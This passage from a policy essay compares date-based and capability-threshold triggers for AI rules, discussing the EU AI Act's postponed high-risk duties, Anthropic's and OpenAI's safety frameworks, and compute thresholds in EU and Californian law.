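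The choice made less practical difference than one would expect from the argument. The Commission's condition could have started the Annex III duties before December 2027 only if the confirmation had come before 2 June 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the standards bodies adopted a quality management standard on 12 July 2026 and lists 14 October 2026 as its effective date. If the Commission had confirmed on that day that the standard was enough, the duties would have started on 14 April 2027, more than seven months before the fixed date. But quality management is only one of the duties, so a confirmation that early was unlikely.

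The argument from certainty also has a weakness, since the original date was fixed too. According to the adopted law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that date was abandoned because the standards and national authorities were not ready in time. To prevent another delay, the law tells the Commission to have the supporting measures in place "in due time", but the new dates apply whether or not the Commission does so. If the standards are late again, companies will have a precedent for asking for more time.

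The amending law that postponed the Annex III duties took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, only six days before the duties were due to start. Companies that had bet on a delay saved money that those preparing on time had spent early, so the next fixed date will be less credible.

Moving a date can also have permanent effects. If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The 16-month postponement for Annex III therefore delays people's protection, and new systems first sold during those months may never have to comply.

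The Commission estimated that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It carried out no separate impact assessment, where it would naturally have estimated the harm from a later start. Finding the best date under the cost model requires estimates of both the rule's burden and the harm the rule prevents, and the Commission estimated only the burden.

Some critics object more to the AI Act's duties than to the date they take effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic, so the EU has only gained time. On this view, choosing a better date or condition for triggering the duties would not solve the problem.

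Dates have one political advantage, in that negotiators can find a midpoint between two dates much more easily than between two definitions of a dangerous capability. The AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content from 2 August 2026. For systems already on the market, the Commission proposed six extra months and Parliament proposed three, and they settled on four.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

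AI companies' safety frameworks come closest to the if-then commitments that Karnofsky described. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, ties safeguards to AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under the 2025 version, Anthropic had to apply its ASL-3 safeguards once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These safeguards included filters against dangerous requests and stronger protection against model theft.

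On 22 May 2025 Anthropic applied these safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. It had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold, but its tests, which had ruled this out for earlier models, could no longer do so. The cost model supports this kind of decision. If the harm is nine times the burden, as in the earlier example, a company should act at a 10% chance that the model has the capability, long before its tests are conclusive.

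A company can also keep a threshold the same but change what it must do when the threshold is reached. Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer required protecting a model from sophisticated insiders. Someone who checked only whether the threshold had moved would have missed this change.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. In the third version, it drops its promise to hold back a model, whatever its competitors do, until the required safeguards are ready. It also separates the steps it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take. One of its reasons was that the thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Models had come close to them, and tests could not settle whether they had crossed them. Competition was another reason, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind.

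OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works similarly, with ratings for each type of risk. Under its 2023 version, a model could be rated "High" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks if it either enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat or gave meaningful help to someone with only basic training. In the AI Digest survey, many forecasters argued that models would struggle to develop new kinds of threats. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that but wrong about help for non-experts, which alone was enough for a "High" rating.

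OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. Like Anthropic, it acted as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2, released that December, seemed to have met the threshold. The rating and the capability can therefore arrive at different times, and people who forecast a rating are predicting how cautious a company will be as well as how fast AI will improve.

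A company can also remove a threshold altogether. The same forecasters gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its persuasion rating from medium to high in 2025. In April OpenAI dropped the category from its framework and left the risk to its other policies, such as its rules on how people may use its models. This made the forecast void rather than censored, because no later event could settle it. Anyone who had planned to act on that rating also lost their trigger, although the risk remained. By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025.

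### Laws keyed to what AI can do

Legislators can set the threshold by law instead of leaving it to the company, but they then have to define the capability. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits. It has not become law.

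The precursor traits serve as a buffer, but that buffer may begin too early. The magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use. If so, the ban would start on the day the law took effect, as it would with a date trigger. Supporters may want that, but the bill would then lose the main political advantage of an if-then rule, its appeal to people who doubt the danger.

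Most legislators have avoided the problem by measuring computing power instead. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", but the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and applies its heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

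A developer can calculate the number of operations before training begins, so detection takes almost no time. But computing power is only a proxy for ability. Toner points out that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, so a model below the threshold today may be able to do more than one that was above it two years ago. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, also relied on computing power and cost. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing it in 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

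Both laws in force allow for their thresholds becoming outdated. The European Commission can change the EU's figure without a new law, and a California state department must advise every year, starting in 2027, on whether to update the definitions in SB 53.

### Why both kinds of trigger move

| Rule | What starts it | Who measures it | What happened to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed, 2011–12 | A date | Nobody needs to | Moved later twice, then replaced |
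| Fed, 2012–14 | Unemployment and inflation | A statistics agency and the Fed | Dropped shortly before unemployment crossed it |
| Thames Estuary 2100 | Sea level and other indicators, with a lead time | Environment Agency | One deadline moved 15 years earlier, method kept |
| EU high-risk duties | A date | Nobody needs to | Moved 12 to 16 months later |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 | A model's ability to help make weapons | Anthropic | Safeguards applied before a clear result, policy later rewritten |
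| OpenAI's persuasion rating | A model's ability to persuade | OpenAI | Removed |

One date moved because the economy was still weak, and the other because the standards were unfinished. The thresholds changed because of problems with measurement or changes in scope. Unemployment was no longer a good measure of what the Fed wanted to know, Anthropic's tests were inconclusive, and OpenAI decided that other policies should cover persuasion. Advocates of either kind of trigger can therefore point to failures of the other.

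Six cases cannot show whether date triggers or threshold triggers get changed more often. These cases are well known partly because someone changed them, and a rule that starts on its original date attracts little attention. They also differ in what was at stake and how much freedom the rule-makers had.

How easily an institution can change its trigger may matter more than whether the trigger is a date or a threshold. To move its dates, the EU needed a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both Parliament and the Council, which took almost eight months. The Fed needed one vote of its own committee, and OpenAI only had to publish a new version of its framework.
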